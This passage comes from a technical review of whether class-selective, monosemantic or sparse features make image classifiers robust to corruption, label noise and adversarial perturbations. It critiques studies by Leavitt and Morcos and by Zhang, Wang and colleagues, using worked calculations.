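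The attack results are less reliable than the corruption results. PGD could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, but each step was only 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 40 steps Leavitt and Morcos used in one analysis could change a pixel by about one level at most. They checked for gradient masking by testing the networks on images designed to fool ordinary networks, and the selective networks also withstood the strongest of these images better. But Fischer's information bottlenecks had also passed this kind of check before stronger attacks broke such models.

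Leavitt and Morcos also found that the gradient of the output with respect to the image was smaller in selective networks. This supports their result only if the margins between classes did not shrink too, because halving every class score halves the gradient without changing any prediction on clean or attacked images.

### The explanation from dimensionality

To explain the reversal, Leavitt and Morcos counted the independent directions a layer uses, defined as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in its activations. Less selective networks used more directions in their early layers. Leavitt and Morcos also counted the directions in the difference between a layer's activations on clean and disturbed images. This difference spread over more directions in less selective networks, and over more under attack than under corruption.

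Leavitt and Morcos also measured how strongly each channel reacts to small image changes. In less selective networks, a channel's sensitivity varied less from one image to the next. An attacker can therefore count on most channels to respond, which they describe as a larger attack surface.

A small calculation shows how selective channels could make a network less stable under corruption but more stable under attack. Suppose a class score is the average of 100 unselective channels, and a disturbance can shift each one by 0.1. If a corruption shifts them up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically moves by 0.1/√100 = 0.01. An attack that pushes all of them down lowers the score by 0.1. Now suppose the score is the average of ten selective channels, only three of which react to changes in this image. A corruption then typically moves the score by 0.1 × √3/10, or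 about 0.017, and an attack lowers it by 0.03.

The measurements fit this account but do not prove it, because dimensionality changed only as a by-product of selectivity. Sanyal and colleagues lowered a layer's rank directly, but their clearest gains against attack seem to have come from gradient masking. In the networks of Stevinson and colleagues, lower effective dimension was associated with more interference between features, which should make attacks easier.

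### Why class selectivity is not concept alignment

A channel can detect a concept perfectly and still have low class selectivity. Four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 (cat, deer, dog and horse) are furry mammals. A channel that outputs 1 for fur and 0 otherwise has μ_max = 1 and μ_rest = 3/9, so its selectivity is 0.5. A channel that responds to wheels, lettering and road surfaces would have a selectivity of 1 if these appeared only in pictures of trucks, so raising α would favour it over the fur channel even though it mixes three concepts.

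High class selectivity can work against the benefit that Koh and colleagues expected from concepts shared by many species. A loss that rewards channels for responding to a single class discourages this sharing, and it rewards responses to a background cue as much as to a feature of the animal. Leavitt and Morcos's results therefore do not predict how a concept bottleneck would behave under corruption or attack.

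### Features with a single meaning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, report the opposite result for noisy images. (They are a different team from the one behind the matched comparison of classifiers.) They compare ordinary features with monosemantic ones, which they obtained in two ways:

- Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) changes the training of the backbone. Ordinary contrastive learning teaches a network, without labels, to give two altered copies of one picture similar features and different pictures dissimilar ones. NCL adds a ReLU to the features before comparing them, and most channels end up responding to few images.
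- A sparse autoencoder leaves the backbone as it is and re-describes its 2,048 features, with only the 256 largest channel values kept for each image.

The main experiment trains a linear classifier on frozen ResNet-18 features after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. The test labels are correct.

| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | NCL |
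|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 54.5% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 49.9% | 51.3% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 44.9% |

The gains are large when most labels are wrong. Even then, the correct label is 11 times as common as any single wrong one, because the errors are spread over 99 classes. A classifier can still do well if it learns the general pattern and doesn't memorise individual errors. But label noise is a fault in the training data, so the results give little evidence about whether a finished model withstands shifted or attacked images.

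Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images, then tested them on images with added random noise and on sketches and restyled versions of the same 100 classes. They report that classifiers using either kind of monosemantic feature were more accurate than those using ordinary features, and that the advantage grew as the noise got stronger.

In the few-shot test, they fine-tuned the whole network on 10% to 100% of ImageNet-100, either normally or with a ReLU before the final layer. With 10% of the images, the ReLU raised accuracy by 3.9 points but lowered accuracy on the training images, which suggests less overfitting. The test does not measure transfer, since the network had already seen ImageNet-100 without labels. Ten per cent is also about 130 images per class, far more than in the one-image tests of other few-shot studies.

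### Testing whether the axes matter

The rotation argument also applies to the label-noise experiment. Multiplying all NCL features by a random rotation Q would turn every channel into a mixture. With ordinary gradient descent from zero weights, the classifier would reach WQᵀ at each step where it otherwise reached W, so its predictions would be the same after any number of steps and with any share of wrong labels. (An optimiser that scales each weight separately, such as Adam, would break this equivalence.) The rotated features would be just as robust despite no longer being monosemantic, so the gain must come from what NCL changed in the features themselves, not from how they line up with the channels.

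The measure of monosemanticity raises a similar doubt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use semantic consistency, the share of images activating a channel that belong to the most common class among them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same measure for vision models. Like Leavitt and Morcos's index, semantic consistency is based on classes rather than concepts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that correctly classified images tend to activate more consistent channels, but this nearly follows from the definition, because a class with its own channel is easy to recognise.

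Their theoretical argument compares two features in a toy model. An input has two concept strengths, x₁ and x₂, and the label is 1 if x₁ is larger. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the mixed one is x₁ − x₂. They score each feature by

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁),

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation within each labelled class. Without label noise the mixed feature scores higher, at 10.2 against 6.2. They prove that the order reverses once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

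But J depends on the units. Doubling every value of x₁ halves its score, although a classifier would do just as well. At a noise rate of 25%, x₁ scores about 2.10 and the mixed feature about 2.09. Dividing by √(σ₀σ₁) instead removes the dependence on units, and the mixed feature then scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.65. The mixed feature also identifies the true label perfectly, since x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when the label is 1, while no threshold on x₁ alone exceeds 77% accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why monosemantic features did better. In a larger toy model with 40 concepts and 20 channels, networks without superposition were more robust to noise, but they also stored fewer concepts.

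### Sparsity as the likelier cause

Both NCL and the sparse autoencoder make features sparser as well as more selective. Raising selectivity in Leavitt and Morcos's networks did not make them sparse. Even at α = 0.7, most channels were active on at least 80% of the images. These networks did no better on corrupted images, whereas features that were both sparse and selective did better on noisy ones. This suggests that the gain comes from sparsity, although the two studies also used different training methods and changed different layers.

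Sparsity could remove noise regardless of what the channels represent. If noise adds an independent error of 0.1 to each of 2,048 channels, the total error vector has a length of 0.1 × √2,048, or about 4.5. If the layer keeps only 256 channels, and the noise does not change which ones, the length falls to 1.6. Alignment can still help indirectly, because keeping only the largest channels loses less information when a few of them describe the image well. Researchers could measure that contribution by rotating the features before selecting the largest ones, while keeping the number of active channels fixed.

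Two 2026 papers extend sparse features to CLIP. *Sparse CLIP* trains the model to produce sparse features from the start and reports competitive performance on downstream tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* proposes using sparse autoencoders for robust fine-tuning. The same rotation test would show whether any robustness in these models depends on what their channels mean.

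*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tests sparsity under attack, using features that need not match any concept. It compares principal component analysis (PCA), in which each feature is a weighted sum of all pixels, with a sparse version that gives most pixels a weight of zero. A small network on the sparse features withstood both direct and black-box attacks better, and its ordinary accuracy remained competitive. If an attacker can change each pixel by ε, a feature with pixel weights w can move by at most

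ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

If each pixel can change by at most ε, a feature with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels can move by 10ε. A feature with a weight of 0.5 on each of four pixels has a weight vector of the same length but can move by only 2ε. This protection comes from using fewer pixels per feature, so it does not require the feature to have a meaning. The experiment uses a simple linear projection of the pixels, and larger architectures are left to future work.
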